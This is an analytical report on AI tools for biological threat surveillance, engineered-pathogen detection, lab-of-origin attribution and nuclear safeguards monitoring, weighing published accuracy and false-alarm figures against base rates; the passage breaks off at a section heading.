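Infected people shed traces of a virus or bacterium into the sewers, often before they see a doctor and sometimes without ever feeling ill. Laboratories test sewage from each treatment works for the genetic material of chosen organisms. Software then tracks the concentrations over time, corrects for factors such as rain, which dilutes the samples, and flags any sustained rise.

The US National Wastewater Surveillance System, built during the COVID-19 pandemic, has given four to seven days' warning of surges in patients, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. That is probably the best-established lead time in this field, and it is enough for a hospital to rearrange its staff. But those surges were of a disease that everyone already knew about, whereas a deliberate release would begin with a few infected people and possibly an organism that nobody was testing for.

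The system relies mainly on tests for known organisms, and its present design cannot detect new or engineered ones. It covers about 42% of the US population. An attack or natural outbreak among the other 58% would show up only when infected people travelled or saw a doctor. Congress paid for the system through emergency appropriations and has never given it a permanent budget.

Wastewater monitoring can't detect a pathogen before it infects people, because it measures what infected people excrete. Air sampling could in principle, and the United States tried it on a large scale.

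### BioWatch and the cost of looking for rare events

The US government launched BioWatch in 2003, after the anthrax letters of 2001, to detect an airborne attack on a major city. Pumps drew air through filters at fixed sites in more than 30 cities. Staff collected the filters, usually once a day, and laboratories tested them for genetic material from a short list of organisms. Results could arrive more than a day after a release, which is too late for masks to help but might still leave time to hand out antibiotics.

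In its first decade the network reported listed organisms dozens of times, and investigators traced none of those reports to an attack. Such reports could occur even when the laboratory work was sound, because some of the listed organisms, and harmless relatives that resemble them, live naturally in soil and animals, and wind carries their genetic material onto filters. Officials disputed the term "false positive" because the test had found something real, but that distinction is little help to a mayor deciding whether to close an underground railway.

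Almost any network of this kind would have the same problem. Suppose it tests 500 filters a day, and one harmless filter in 10,000 tests positive. Few medical tests have a false positive rate that low, but the network would still produce about 18 false alarms a year. If a real attack happens once in twenty years, officials will deal with about 365 false alarms for each real one. After the first dozen, they have good reason to wait for other evidence before acting, which loses some of the time the samplers were supposed to save.

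A better algorithm would have helped only with better information, such as whether several samplers downwind of one another had produced positive results together. The source-estimation methods described above can combine such evidence, but software can't make the distinction from a single filter if the filter lacks the information needed.

BioWatch was also built for a particular list of threats. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues judge that it has not kept up with the range of organisms, targets and methods an attacker could now choose.

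### Sequencing everything in a sample

Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material in a sample without needing a preset list of pathogens to look for. A sample of sewage or air yields millions of short genetic sequences, most of them from harmless bacteria. Software discards the human sequences, compares the rest with databases of known organisms, and examines those that don't match.

The software can flag a known pathogen in a place where it isn't normally found. It can also flag an unfamiliar string that becomes steadily more common. If a string turns up 2, 4, 9 and 17 times in equally large samples over four weeks, something may be multiplying in the population, even if nobody knows what it is. The increase may also be harmless. Sewage is full of plant viruses from food, and a new salad in supermarkets could produce the same curve. A program that tracks a million strings, each with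 a one in 10,000 chance of looking suspicious in a given week, will produce about 100 false leads every week that somebody has to examine.

A third possible sign of engineering is a sequence that joins pieces of genetic material not normally found together. *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) explains that this is hard to detect in wastewater because sequencing there yields many small fragments instead of whole genomes. Databases of "natural" sequences also contain mislabelled engineered material, so a program trained on them learns to treat some engineered sequences as natural.

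The non-profit SecureBio is expanding this kind of monitoring through its Nucleic Acid Observatory, but Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that nobody has deployed it across the United States. Their targets are to sequence everything at all US wastewater sites within five years, and to provide next-day results for priority samples at sites covering 80% of the population. They want a person to review every anomaly before officials make any consequential decision, which seems wise given the arithmetic above.

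These systems are harder to compare than radiation detectors because they have no shared limit on false alarms like the one in the RADAI benchmark. The same Harvard authors found that US agencies either have not defined standards for coverage, delay and performance or have defined them differently. They also found that no working US system combines environmental, clinical, genomic and behavioural data in real time. A vendor can therefore quote a lead time without giving a false-alarm rate, and a buyer has no agreed standard for judging the claim.

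### Was the organism engineered?

Outbreak investigators need early samples, a clear picture of where and how the disease spread, and reference material to compare the organism with, but they often lack at least one of these. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat for the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk in 1979, and outsiders needed more than a decade to establish that the organism had escaped from a weapons plant. Software would not have given them earlier access to the city. The FBI took until 2008 to name Bruce Ivins, a US government scientist, as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute.

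AI may help with the narrower question of whether someone has altered an organism's genes. The main public effort was Finding Engineering-Linked Indicators (FELIX), a six-year programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. IARPA's *FELIX* page describes earlier methods as typically costly, slow and able to find only some kinds of change. The programme produced one laboratory platform and four computational tools, according to Berkeley Lab's *Natural or Not* (2023). A separate team at Berkeley designed the test samples and made them harder over time.

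One of the tools, GUARDIAN, runs several programs on the same sequencing data. Some look for DNA parts known to be used in genetic engineering, and others learn what natural genomes look like and flag sequences that differ. *Ensemble Detection of DNA Engineering Signatures* (Adler, Bader and colleagues, 2024) describes a final test on 100 samples, 60 of which contained inserted genetic material. The developers did not know which samples these were.

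| How GUARDIAN reached its answer | Missed-detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts reviewed the programs' findings | 35% | 20% |
| At least two programs had to agree | 38% | 5% |

The false-alarm rate was 72% when any single program could raise the alarm. Requiring the programs to agree removed most of these false alarms because the programs tend to make different mistakes. The analysis took under two hours, compared with five days for the experts.

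This is one of the better tests in the field because another team prepared the samples, although that team's leader, Susan Celniker, also co-wrote the paper. The test was small, so two false alarms in 40 samples are compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from under 1% to about 17%. The table covers only insertions, which GUARDIAN identified most consistently. Most of the FELIX systems had trouble with small edits, and the researchers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists add that some ways of changing an organism leave no detectable trace.

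The meaning of a result depends heavily on the base rate. If GUARDIAN screened routine samples of which one in 1,000 had such an insertion, only about one flag in 80 would be correct. In an outbreak that already looked odd, investigators might start with a 20% probability that the pathogen was engineered. A flag would raise that to about 76%, while a negative result would lower it only to about 9%, which would not rule out engineering. The tool is therefore much more useful for examining a suspicious case than for finding one.

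Finding one altered genome among the thousands in a sewage sample is harder still. *What are our genetic engineering detection capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this as a separate problem and notes that many FELIX results were unpublished when it was written. Evidence of engineering does not prove hostile intent, because vaccines, crops and much ordinary research involve altered organisms.

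### Which laboratory's habits does it resemble?

Genetic engineers can usually reach the same result in several ways. Which parts they choose and how they join them depend on their training, their habits and the materials they have on hand. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (Lewis et al., 2020) calls the combination of these choices a "methodological signature". A signature can be distinctive even if no single choice is unusual. If three independent choices are each typical of one laboratory in ten, only about one laboratory in 1,000 will make all three.

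Nearly all the published work uses plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. Laboratories deposit them with Addgene, a repository that sends copies to other researchers, and each record names the depositor. A program takes a plasmid's sequence, sometimes with details such as the host species, and returns a score for every laboratory in its training data.

Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, trained a neural network on 42,364 sequences from 2,230 laboratories. Alley, Turpin and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*, used a network that reads each sequence in order and predicts its origin from among more than 1,300 laboratories. Instead of a neural network, Wang, Kille and colleagues (2021), in *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin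 prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment*, used a program that lines up the unknown plasmid with known ones and shows which stretches of DNA led to its answer.

The largest test was a public contest in 2020, which used 81,833 plasmids from 3,751 laboratories. Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge*, report that 299 teams submitted answers. The organisers hid the names of the laboratories in the test set and kept related plasmids together, so that a program could not score well just by recognising a slightly modified copy of a training plasmid.

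| Method | First choice correct | Right laboratory among the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt | 48% | 70% |
| Standard sequence search (BLAST) | just over 65% | about 75% |
| Alley and colleagues | 70% | 85% |
| Wang and colleagues | 76% | 85% |
| Contest winner | 81.9% | 94.9% |
| Average of the four prizewinners | 83.1% | 95.1% |

The studies did not all use the same version of the data, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, picking the right laboratory out of more than a thousand about four times in five is impressive. BLAST (second row), a standard tool that biologists have used since the 1990s to find similar sequences, got about two plasmids in three right on its own. Machine learning added perhaps 17 percentage points to that, and one prizewinning team used no neural networks and needed less than an hour of ordinary computing time.

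### Why a ranked list is not proof

An investigator who wants to rule laboratories out needs a list that almost certainly includes the right one. The contest winner had to list 11 candidates to include the right one 95% of the time, and 299 to include it 99% of the time. Even the combined prizewinners needed 177 out of 1,314 at the 99% level. Such a list could narrow an inquiry, but it would not support a prosecution or sanctions.

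The scores also look more precise than they are. A program is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In the contest, three of the four prizewinners were off by an average of 23.5 percentage points, so a minister who heard "90% certain" from one of them would have been badly misinformed. The fourth was off by only 3.4. The problem can probably be fixed, since the contest did not penalise bad calibration. Alley and colleagues had also designed their program to be weighed against other evidence.

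A more basic trouble is that these programs choose from a closed list. Suppose investigators find three design choices in a sequence. Laboratory A makes each of them 80% of the time, and laboratory B makes each of them 30% of the time. If the choices are independent and the two laboratories seemed equally likely at first, the probabilities are

$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3+0.3^3} \approx 95\%$$

for A and 5% for B. But suppose a former student of A's director runs laboratory C, works in exactly the same way and has never deposited a plasmid anywhere. With C on the list, A and C come out at about 49% each. A program that has never heard of C will report 95% for A, and nothing in its output will show that anything is wrong. The search for a gas release among three listed places had the same flaw.

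Real databases have many such gaps. The contest organisers could not train a program to recognise laboratories with fewer than ten plasmids, so they put all of these laboratories in one category called "Unknown Engineered". The category covered 2,438 of the 3,751 laboratories, or 65%, but only 7.5% of the sequences. The headline accuracy is an average over plasmids, so it mostly reflects laboratories that deposit many. Better use of small samples may help somewhat. *Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids* (Camargo and Soares, 2021) describes a method that placed the right laboratory in its top ten 76% of the time with only 10% of the sequences. No such method can identify a laboratory with no sequences in the database.

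Many of the laboratories that would matter most in a security investigation are missing from repositories like Addgene. Most of those that handle dangerous pathogens under high containment are absent, and a secret weapons laboratory would be unlikely to deposit its work. An unusual laboratory may also use parts and methods that are rare in the program's training data, in which case the program will attribute its work to whichever familiar laboratory's work is most similar. These errors would probably fall disproportionately on open, productive laboratories, which could then be wrongly blamed.

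Where a laboratory is secret, researchers writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists suggest identifying its country instead, on the theory that nearby laboratories share methods. In 2020, researchers at MIT identified the right country, out of 33, for more than 75% of plasmids. But scientists train abroad and take their habits home, and nobody can check the theory against laboratories whose existence is secret. A wrong answer would also mean falsely accusing a whole state.

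Even a correct match identifies only who designed a sequence. Someone else may have ordered, borrowed or stolen it, and a capable attacker may plant another laboratory's signature. The same researchers expect reliable attribution to also need epidemiology, the geography of the outbreak and secret intelligence.

### Where attribution stands in 2026

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that AI research had not yet given the United States an effective national attribution capability. The accuracy figure they cite is still the 81.9% from the 2020 contest. They call genetic fingerprints "readily identifiable" based on that figure, which goes too far. Crook and colleagues, who analysed the contest, describe its data as a highly simplified version of the problem, with well-curated sequences of broadly similar kinds and a known author for each. Investigators in a real outbreak may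 have damaged samples and incomplete sequences.

The newest model discussed in the Harvard paper is PlasmidGPT, published in 2026. Its developers trained it on more than 153,000 engineered plasmids, nearly twice as many as the contest used. It works somewhat like a language model for DNA, and can recognise patterns associated with particular laboratories and help design new sequences. Training on more plasmids should improve accuracy on plasmids. The main problem for pathogens is a lack of data, since few engineered pathogen genomes are public and programs trained mostly on plasmids will have limited accuracy on pathogens.

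One possible bridge is viral vectors, disabled viruses that researchers use to deliver genes. Addgene holds just over 1,000 of them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article estimates that a good system would need ten to a hundred times as many, with at least ten examples from each of several thousand laboratories. Its first author, Oliver Crook, also led the contest paper, so he has reason to be enthusiastic about the algorithms. Collecting sequences from high-containment laboratories would also create a security risk, and the article says governments may have to take over that work and keep it secret. Outsiders would then find it harder to check how well the systems perform.

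Companies have begun to make larger claims. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. A blinded test like the one GUARDIAN went through would be the obvious way to check this claim.

### The Commission's case for AI, and the shortage of everything else

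The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is a privately funded group of former senior US policymakers, established in 2014 and now based at the Atlantic Council, according to the council's article *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*. In 2021 the commission proposed an "Apollo Program" of fifteen technologies to defend against biological threats. In July 2026 it made AI the sixteenth, the first addition since the programme began. HSToday's *Biodefense Commission Adds AI as New Technology Priority in Preparedness Effort* reports that the decision followed a public meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

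The Commission's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) argues that AI is making biological weapons easier to develop, that restrictions on AI models and DNA suppliers will leave gaps, and that defenders therefore need the same technology. The Commission wants funding for programs that find unusual patterns across human, animal, plant and environmental data. For attribution, it wants reference databases, methods for finding the laboratory of origin, and tools to distinguish natural sequences from those that AI has generated or optimised. It also asks developers of biological design software to have the software mark its output so that it can be traced, though this would help only when users leave the marks in place.

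The case for urgency is stronger than the evidence that the tools work. The Commission writes that AI models built for biology can sort surveillance data "faster and at lower cost than any prior method", but its only cited sources for this are two announcements by OpenAI about its own product. The Commission gives no lead time or false-alarm rate.

Asha George, the Commission's executive director, told Congress that the country lacked "a plan and apparatus" for determining how and why biological events begin (George (2023), in *Statement for the Record*). The Commission's later report *Seeking the Source* concludes that methods have improved since the anthrax letters but that the country is still not fully ready to determine who is responsible for the next attack, according to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire. The report adds that AI might design agents that escape existing attribution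 methods but can also help those methods keep pace.

RAND (2026) proposes nine layers of defence, three of which are meant to deter attackers through early warning, attribution and a rapid response to outbreaks. The reasoning is that a state or well-funded group may hold back if it expects to be caught. RAND cautions that some of the layers will take years to build and that several lose their effect if the United States acts alone.

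The main objection to putting AI first is that the tools for modern monitoring already exist. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues make this argument and say the urgent work is in governance, money and institutions. In 2025 the US health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, including $8.9 billion from grants that paid for disease monitoring, outbreak detection and laboratory testing. States sued, but in many cases the money has not come back. Health departments reported losing the staff who ran syndromic surveillance and the technicians who send and receive electronic laboratory results. *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*, by a bipartisan group at the Washington think tank CSIS, also calls for reversing the decline of US biodefence.

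Institutions can fail even when the data exist. A federal centre has been responsible for combining biosurveillance data since 2007, but the Harvard authors call that mandate ineffective. Health officials are trained to respond to disease rather than to judge an adversary's intentions, while intelligence analysts rarely use live health data in their assessments. If a program correctly flagged an engineered virus, someone with the clearance and authority would still need to pass the finding between the two groups.

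The two camps disagree less than this suggests, and mostly over what to fund first. The Commission says that datasets, test facilities and trained people must be in place before a crisis, and the Harvard paper describes AI as the only practical way to process the data from a national sequencing network. On present evidence, the case for funding laboratories, samples and staff first is stronger, because a model can't analyse sewage that nobody collected or recognise a laboratory whose work isn't in its training data.

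## Monitoring nuclear facilities and materials

Nuclear inspectors usually start with a list of what to check, which outbreak investigators lack. States under safeguards declare what nuclear material they hold and where they keep it, and inspectors spend much of their time checking those declarations. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 on-site verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua.

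AI has made the most progress at sites that states have declared, where a camera may film the same room for years and software can learn what normal work looks like there. Finding undeclared sites is much harder, partly because there are few known examples to learn from.

### Reviewing camera footage

An inspector's count of the used fuel in a reactor's storage pond stays valid only as long as nobody moves any fuel. Cameras and seals let the agency keep trusting the count until the next visit. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge. If a camera fails between visits, somebody may have to measure the fuel again.

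Inspectors also have to review surveillance images. The usual software flags every image in which something moved, so it picks up workers, cranes and changes in the lighting as well as fuel. At some facilities, inspectors needed several working days to review one month of footage (Thomas, Passerini and colleagues, 2021, *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*).

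That team, from the IAEA and two US laboratories, trained a neural network to find spent-fuel casks, the heavy containers in which operators move used fuel. They labelled 2,384 images from 23 cameras in five facilities, trained the network on about 1,900 of them and tested it on the other 475. It achieved a "mean average precision" of 92.9%. This measure combines precision (the share of the network's detections that are correct) with recall (the share of real casks that it finds) across all possible thresholds, so it is not the percentage of casks found. The team picked the test images at random, so most of them probably came from cameras that had also supplied training images, and a test on images from a sixth facility would be harder.

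A still image of a cask doesn't show which way it is moving. *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) describes early success with a second network that examines short video clips and indicates when a cask enters or leaves a pond.

By 2024 the IAEA had connected neural networks to its inspectors' review software. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for CANDU power stations, a Canadian design, where inspectors spend a lot of time checking the transfer of spent fuel from ponds to dry storage. Servers process images as they arrive from remote cameras, flag the movements and fill in part of the inspector's report. The developers call the system's accuracy "far superior" to that of motion detection. This is believable, but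 motion detection is not very hard to beat, because it responds to anything that moves.

### A separate classifier for each camera

A network that recognises casks at a CANDU station is of little use in a fuel factory, where the containers and rooms are different. In *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026) therefore train a small model for each camera and each area of interest. An earlier paper from the same group, *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance*, explains that inspectors can't label a large training set for every task because it would take too long and the footage is too sensitive to send to an outside company.

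The method goes roughly like this:

1. A large vision model, which its developers have already trained on other images, converts each camera picture into a list of numbers. Pictures that look alike get similar lists.
2. An inspector chooses an area, such as the edge of a pond, and labels a few pictures as relevant or irrelevant.
3. A small classifier learns to separate the two groups of lists. The large model has already done most of the work, so this step needs few examples and little computing power.
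4. The program selects the pictures whose labels would improve the classifier most, typically those with the least certain scores, and the inspector labels them. This is called active learning. In label propagation, the program also copies labels to very similar pictures.

The inspector repeats the last two steps until the results are good enough. Fifty labels chosen this way might be as useful as several hundred chosen at random.

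If the program selects only uncertain cases for review, the inspector may never see a picture that it has scored wrongly with high confidence. Label propagation can also copy one mistake to hundreds of similar pictures. The finished classifier therefore needs to be tested on footage not used in training.

### From 700 events to 11

The tool comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service. Inspectors from Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, are now introducing it across the EU. The JRC's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that the tool can reduce the number of events needing close review in a six-month period from 700 to 11.

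This figure comes from the developer and measures how much work the tool saves. The JRC adds that the tool is "still spotting everything that matters", but does not report how many events it missed. Casado-Coscolla and colleagues ran a validation campaign at the inspectorates, so inspectors have tried the tool on their own task. However, the campaign was not an outside audit, because staff of the JRC, Euratom's department and the IAEA co-wrote the paper.

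Missed events are the most serious error here, because nobody may ever look at an event that the software has discarded, whereas an inspector can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes. Cutting 700 events to 11 does not show that the software kept the right ones, since a program could make the same cut by discarding events at random.

Showing that a program misses very little takes more examples than one might expect. If its missed-detection rate is $m$, and it finds each event independently of the others, the chance that it finds all of $n$ real events is

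$$(1-m)^n$$

Even a fairly poor program may get a perfect score when $n$ is small. The table shows the highest missed-detection rate that would still give a perfect score at least one time in twenty.

| Real events in the test, all found | Missed-detection rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 11 | 24% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even if all 11 remaining events were real and the tool had missed none, the result from that one period would still be compatible with a tool that misses almost a quarter of events. Inspectors can estimate the miss rate more precisely by running the tool on years of old footage that people have already reviewed in full. Checking a sample of the discarded events helps less. If one of the 689 discarded events mattered, an inspector who checked 50 of them at random would have about a 7% chance of finding it.

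Nearly all old footage shows routine activity, and inspectors have hardly any of someone diverting nuclear material. Tests on this footage therefore measure how well the software finds ordinary fuel movements, not how well it detects diversion. Thomas, Passerini and colleagues had begun experimenting with a network that flags unexpected behaviour without being trained on examples of it. The usual drawback of this approach, known as anomaly detection, is that most unexpected behaviour is harmless.

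The JRC tool may still be useful. People who watch thousands of hours of footage in which almost nothing happens also miss things, and the software quite possibly misses fewer. Cameras are also only one of several checks, so an inspector can still find a broken seal or a missing fuel assembly. Researchers could test the tool by giving it and human reviewers the same footage, with known events in it, and publishing both missed-detection rates.

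### Searching footage with words

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) want to let inspectors search footage by typing what they are looking for. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) uses models that link images and text. Developers train such a model on captioned pictures so that it gives a picture and a matching description similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. When a user types "a cylinder on a trolley", the program converts the phrase into an embedding and ranks the pictures by how close their embeddings are to it.

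An example with lists of only two numbers shows how the ranking works. Suppose the phrase becomes (1, 0), one picture becomes (0.8, 0.6) and another becomes (0.28, 0.96). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a similarity of 0.8 for the first picture and 0.28 for the second, so the first ranks higher. But some picture will always rank first, even if none of them shows a cylinder.

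Unlike the JRC's approach, this method does not require anyone to train a classifier before searching, so an inspector can type a new question and see results immediately. It is probably less reliable on unusual equipment, because captions on ordinary pictures rarely mention fuel casks.

The PNNL team tried its tools at a training exercise. The software processed the pictures overnight, and the team showed the results to participants on the last day. Participants liked the text prompts, which suggests that the tool is convenient but doesn't show whether it finds everything it should. *Building Performance Evaluation Framework of Foundation Models for Nonproliferation*, by Parikh, Rael and colleagues at Los Alamos, addresses this gap by discussing ways to test large general-purpose models on such work.

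### Buildings and changes seen from above

Cameras can only watch places that a state has declared and opened to inspectors. Elsewhere, the IAEA relies heavily on satellite images. It bought 556 in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2024). The total for 2025 was more than 2,800. Analysts use the images to compare a site with its declared layout, to look for new buildings or mines, and to judge whether a plant is running, for instance from the vapour above its cooling towers.

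Much of this work is change detection, which means comparing two aligned images of the same place. The crude way is to compare them pixel by pixel. Suppose each image has 25 million pixels, each covering a square half a metre across. A new shed measuring 10 by 20 metres would change 800 pixels. If shadows, snow and parked cars changed just 2% of the image, or 500,000 pixels, the shed would be very hard to pick out.

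It helps to have a program outline the buildings first and then compare the outlines. In *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets for nuclear nonproliferation and counter-proliferation*, Han, Ha and colleagues (2025) tested a neural network called an attention U-Net to do the outlining. One half of the network shrinks the image to work out what it contains, and the other half expands it again to label each pixel as part of a structure or not. The attention mechanism gives more weight to the areas that seem to matter.

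The researchers trained the program on a public dataset and a set of their own, made from satellite images of well-known nuclear complexes. On images of nuclear facilities from various sources, it outlined most of the structures of interest, with some false positives. They scored it both by pixels and by whole objects, which was sensible because the two scores can differ greatly. At a site with one hall of 10,000 pixels and ten sheds of 100 pixels each, a program that found the hall but missed every shed would get 91% of the building pixels right but find only one of the eleven buildings. It would therefore miss the newest shed, which may well be the building that matters to an inspector.

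Outlining a building also reveals little about what goes on inside it. The study used sites that analysts already knew to be nuclear. Suppose a program instead searched a country with 200,000 industrial buildings, one of which hid an undeclared plant. If its false-alarm rate were one in 1,000, it would flag about 200 harmless buildings and perhaps the right one. That list would be a useful start for analysts who have other clues, but inspectors could hardly demand access to every building on it.

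A false-alarm rate that low would be hard to achieve, because there are few secret nuclear plants to learn from and governments withhold some of the best images. Parada and colleagues add that states can take many different routes to a weapon, so a new plant may not resemble earlier ones. An expert also has to label the available images by hand.

Computer-generated images may partly make up for the shortage of real ones. *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards* explains that public images of objects such as the containers for uranium hexafluoride, a compound used in enrichment, are rare. Sandia National Laboratories made a collection called Limbo, which mixes real and computer-generated images of these containers. Using generated images seems reasonable for a standard container whose appearance is well known. It works less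 well for a secret plant, because the artist would have to guess what the plant looks like, and a neural network trained on the images would learn from that guess.

### Reading papers and trade records

A state that is building up nuclear expertise usually leaves traces in writing. Its scientists publish papers, its universities advertise courses, and its companies import equipment. IAEA analysts compare these traces with the state's declaration. If university physicists publish work on a part of the fuel cycle where the state has declared no activity, the analysts have a reason to ask about it, though there may well be an innocent explanation.

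The IAEA's collection software, the Open-Source Information System, continuously gathers documents from the web for analysts to review and tag. Parada and colleagues point out that the analysts' searches still depend on exact words. A search for "centrifuge" returns thousands of papers about blood samples and misses a paper that uses a different name for the machine. The agency has tested prototypes that rank new documents by likely relevance and sort them by stage of the fuel cycle. Measuring how similar two documents are could also reveal when scientists in two states are working on the same problem.

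Language models could make this even easier, but they sometimes invent facts. The Oak Ridge team suggests a partial remedy called retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches the agency's library for relevant passages, then adds them to the question and has the model answer from them. The analyst can check the answer against the passages, and the agency can update the library without retraining the model. But the search may miss the passage that matters, and the model may then produce a fluent answer from the others.

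An unusual import of pumps, valves or special metals in a trade database is weak evidence on its own, because these goods have many civilian buyers. An analyst would want it to coincide with other evidence, such as new construction on a satellite image.

### Telling explosions from earthquakes

Underground nuclear tests shake the ground, as do tens of thousands of earthquakes and quarry blasts every year. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but the organisation set up for it already runs a worldwide network of sensors to distinguish tests from these other events. This monitoring is separate from IAEA safeguards, and scientists had good methods for it long before neural networks.

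Nobody can bury a bomb 50 km down, so any event that deep is natural. For shallower events, seismologists compare two kinds of wave. P waves arrive first and squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel, while S waves shake it from side to side. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, which makes relatively strong P waves. In most earthquakes, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which makes relatively strong S waves. An event with a P wave of size 6 and an S wave of size 3 has a P-to-S ratio of 2, so it is much more likely to be an explosion than an event with sizes 2 and 8, which has a ratio of 0.25.

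The ratio is harder to use in practice, because rock absorbs the two kinds of wave differently along different paths and background noise hides weak signals. A neural network can learn from the entire recording instead of a single ratio, and could plausibly do better with small events. But training data are again a problem. Most of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests took place before 1992, at a small number of sites, so a network trained on them may partly learn the geology of Nevada or Kazakhstan. Researchers can add mining blasts, but those are chemical explosions, often a series of small charges, so they are only stand-ins, like the substitute chemicals at Dugway.

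Even a network that mislabelled one natural event in 1,000 would raise about 30 false alarms in every 30,000 events it analysed. Seismic data also can't prove that an explosion was nuclear. To find out whether it was, monitors look for radioactive gases that leak from the ground. The treaty leaves the final judgement to its member states.

Current research goes beyond sorting events into two groups. PNNL (2026) describes SeisModal, a model that combines earthquake recordings with location, size and other data, and that scientists can adapt to new questions. The US government's nonproliferation research office funds the project. SeisModal is a general model of earthquakes, not a finished detector of nuclear tests, but a program that models ordinary earthquakes well should be better at detecting other events.

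### What the IAEA considers ready

The IAEA invited 30 outside experts to Vienna in January 2025 to discuss these methods. The summary, the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, says AI already saves effort or improves results in picking out relevant public documents and reviewing surveillance footage. It also says AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions".

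AI analysis of satellite imagery appears less mature. The workshop advised the agency to build its own benchmarks, since a model that does well on ordinary satellite images may do badly on images of nuclear sites. It suggested further experiments with artificial training data and with image-and-text models that might detect unexpected movements of material. It also noted that language models tend to answer even when they lack the necessary information.

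Perhaps the most useful advice was to consider small, traditional programs for well-defined tasks, because they are easier to understand and sometimes perform better. That fits the radiation benchmark, where an older template method beat neural networks when false alarms were strictly limited.

AI has advanced a good deal since that workshop, so some of its technical judgements may already be too cautious. The bar on recommending conclusions is less likely to become outdated, because a more accurate model would not change who is responsible for accusing a government of breaking its promises.

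A year later, the IAEA's plans for AI were still fairly tentative. Its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) announces an initiative called SGAi, whose tasks include identifying where AI would be useful and introducing it. The document lists 17 top-priority capabilities that need outside support, including advanced analytics, which covers AI, and the ability to use newer satellite data, such as radar and heat images. The agency's regular budget pays for inspections, but new tools depend heavily on voluntary contributions from member states.

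### Reasons that a state can check

When inspectors find something odd, they first ask the state to explain it. If the explanation fails, the matter can go to the IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors, and from there to the UN Security Council. A state can answer a specific claim, such as that a cask left the pond on 4 March although the state's records show no transfer that week. If inspectors report only that an AI model gave the site a score of 0.93, the state has nothing specific to answer, and its allies on the board would have an easy excuse to dismiss the finding.

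In their poster *Applied machine learning for next generation nuclear safeguards*, Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues of Sandia and its partner laboratories call traditional safeguards expensive but "interpretable and proven". Machine-learning methods can outperform these safeguards but are harder for operators to interpret.

How much explainability matters depends on what the software does. A camera classifier that flags a picture does not need to give a reason, because the inspector can look at the picture and show it to the state. The discarded pictures are more of a problem, since nobody can say exactly why the program dropped them. Explainability matters most if a program combines trade records, papers and satellite images into one score, because there may be no single document that supports the conclusion.

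Even the suspicion that the IAEA lets AI decide its findings can do harm. In October 2025 its Director General, Rafael Grossi, responding to a question about software from Palantir, a US data-analysis company, denied that the agency blindly followed the conclusions of a "mysterious AI platform" in its work on Iran. He said that AI helps to filter and order information but that inspectors draw the conclusions, according to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025). That account is an AI-written summary of the meeting, so its details need some caution. A government under investigation has a strong incentive to encourage such suspicion, and the agency can answer it only if it can show how it reached its findings.

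### Doctored images

All of these methods depend on the images being genuine. Parada and colleagues warn that a state could use AI to forge satellite images, either to hide its own activities or to incriminate another state, and false incriminating evidence could help cause a crisis. Forging such images is an older practice than AI. They cite a Swedish state agency that hid a government headquarters on aerial photographs by covering the buildings with trees and fields, but convincing forgeries now take much less skill.

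The risk that an image has been falsified differs between sources. The IAEA's own surveillance cameras sit in tamper-resistant housings and add a digital signature to each picture, so a later change to the file would be detectable. More people handle a commercial satellite image, and a photograph from social media may have no traceable history at all.

The Oak Ridge team suggests training AI to find signs that an image has been manipulated. This could help catch careless forgeries, but a detector trained on known fakes may miss those made with a newer method, and it will also flag some genuine images. Getting a second image of the same place from another company, preferably taken with a different kind of sensor, seems more robust, because a forger would then have to make the two images consistent.

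Even well-intentioned image processing also complicates the use of satellite images as evidence. ORNL's *Nuclear safeguards, security in information age requires integrated approach* shows software that removes haze from these images so analysts can see them more clearly. The software has to change pixels to do this, so anyone who plans to put such an image before a board of governments should keep the hazy original.

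### Inspectors and intelligence agencies

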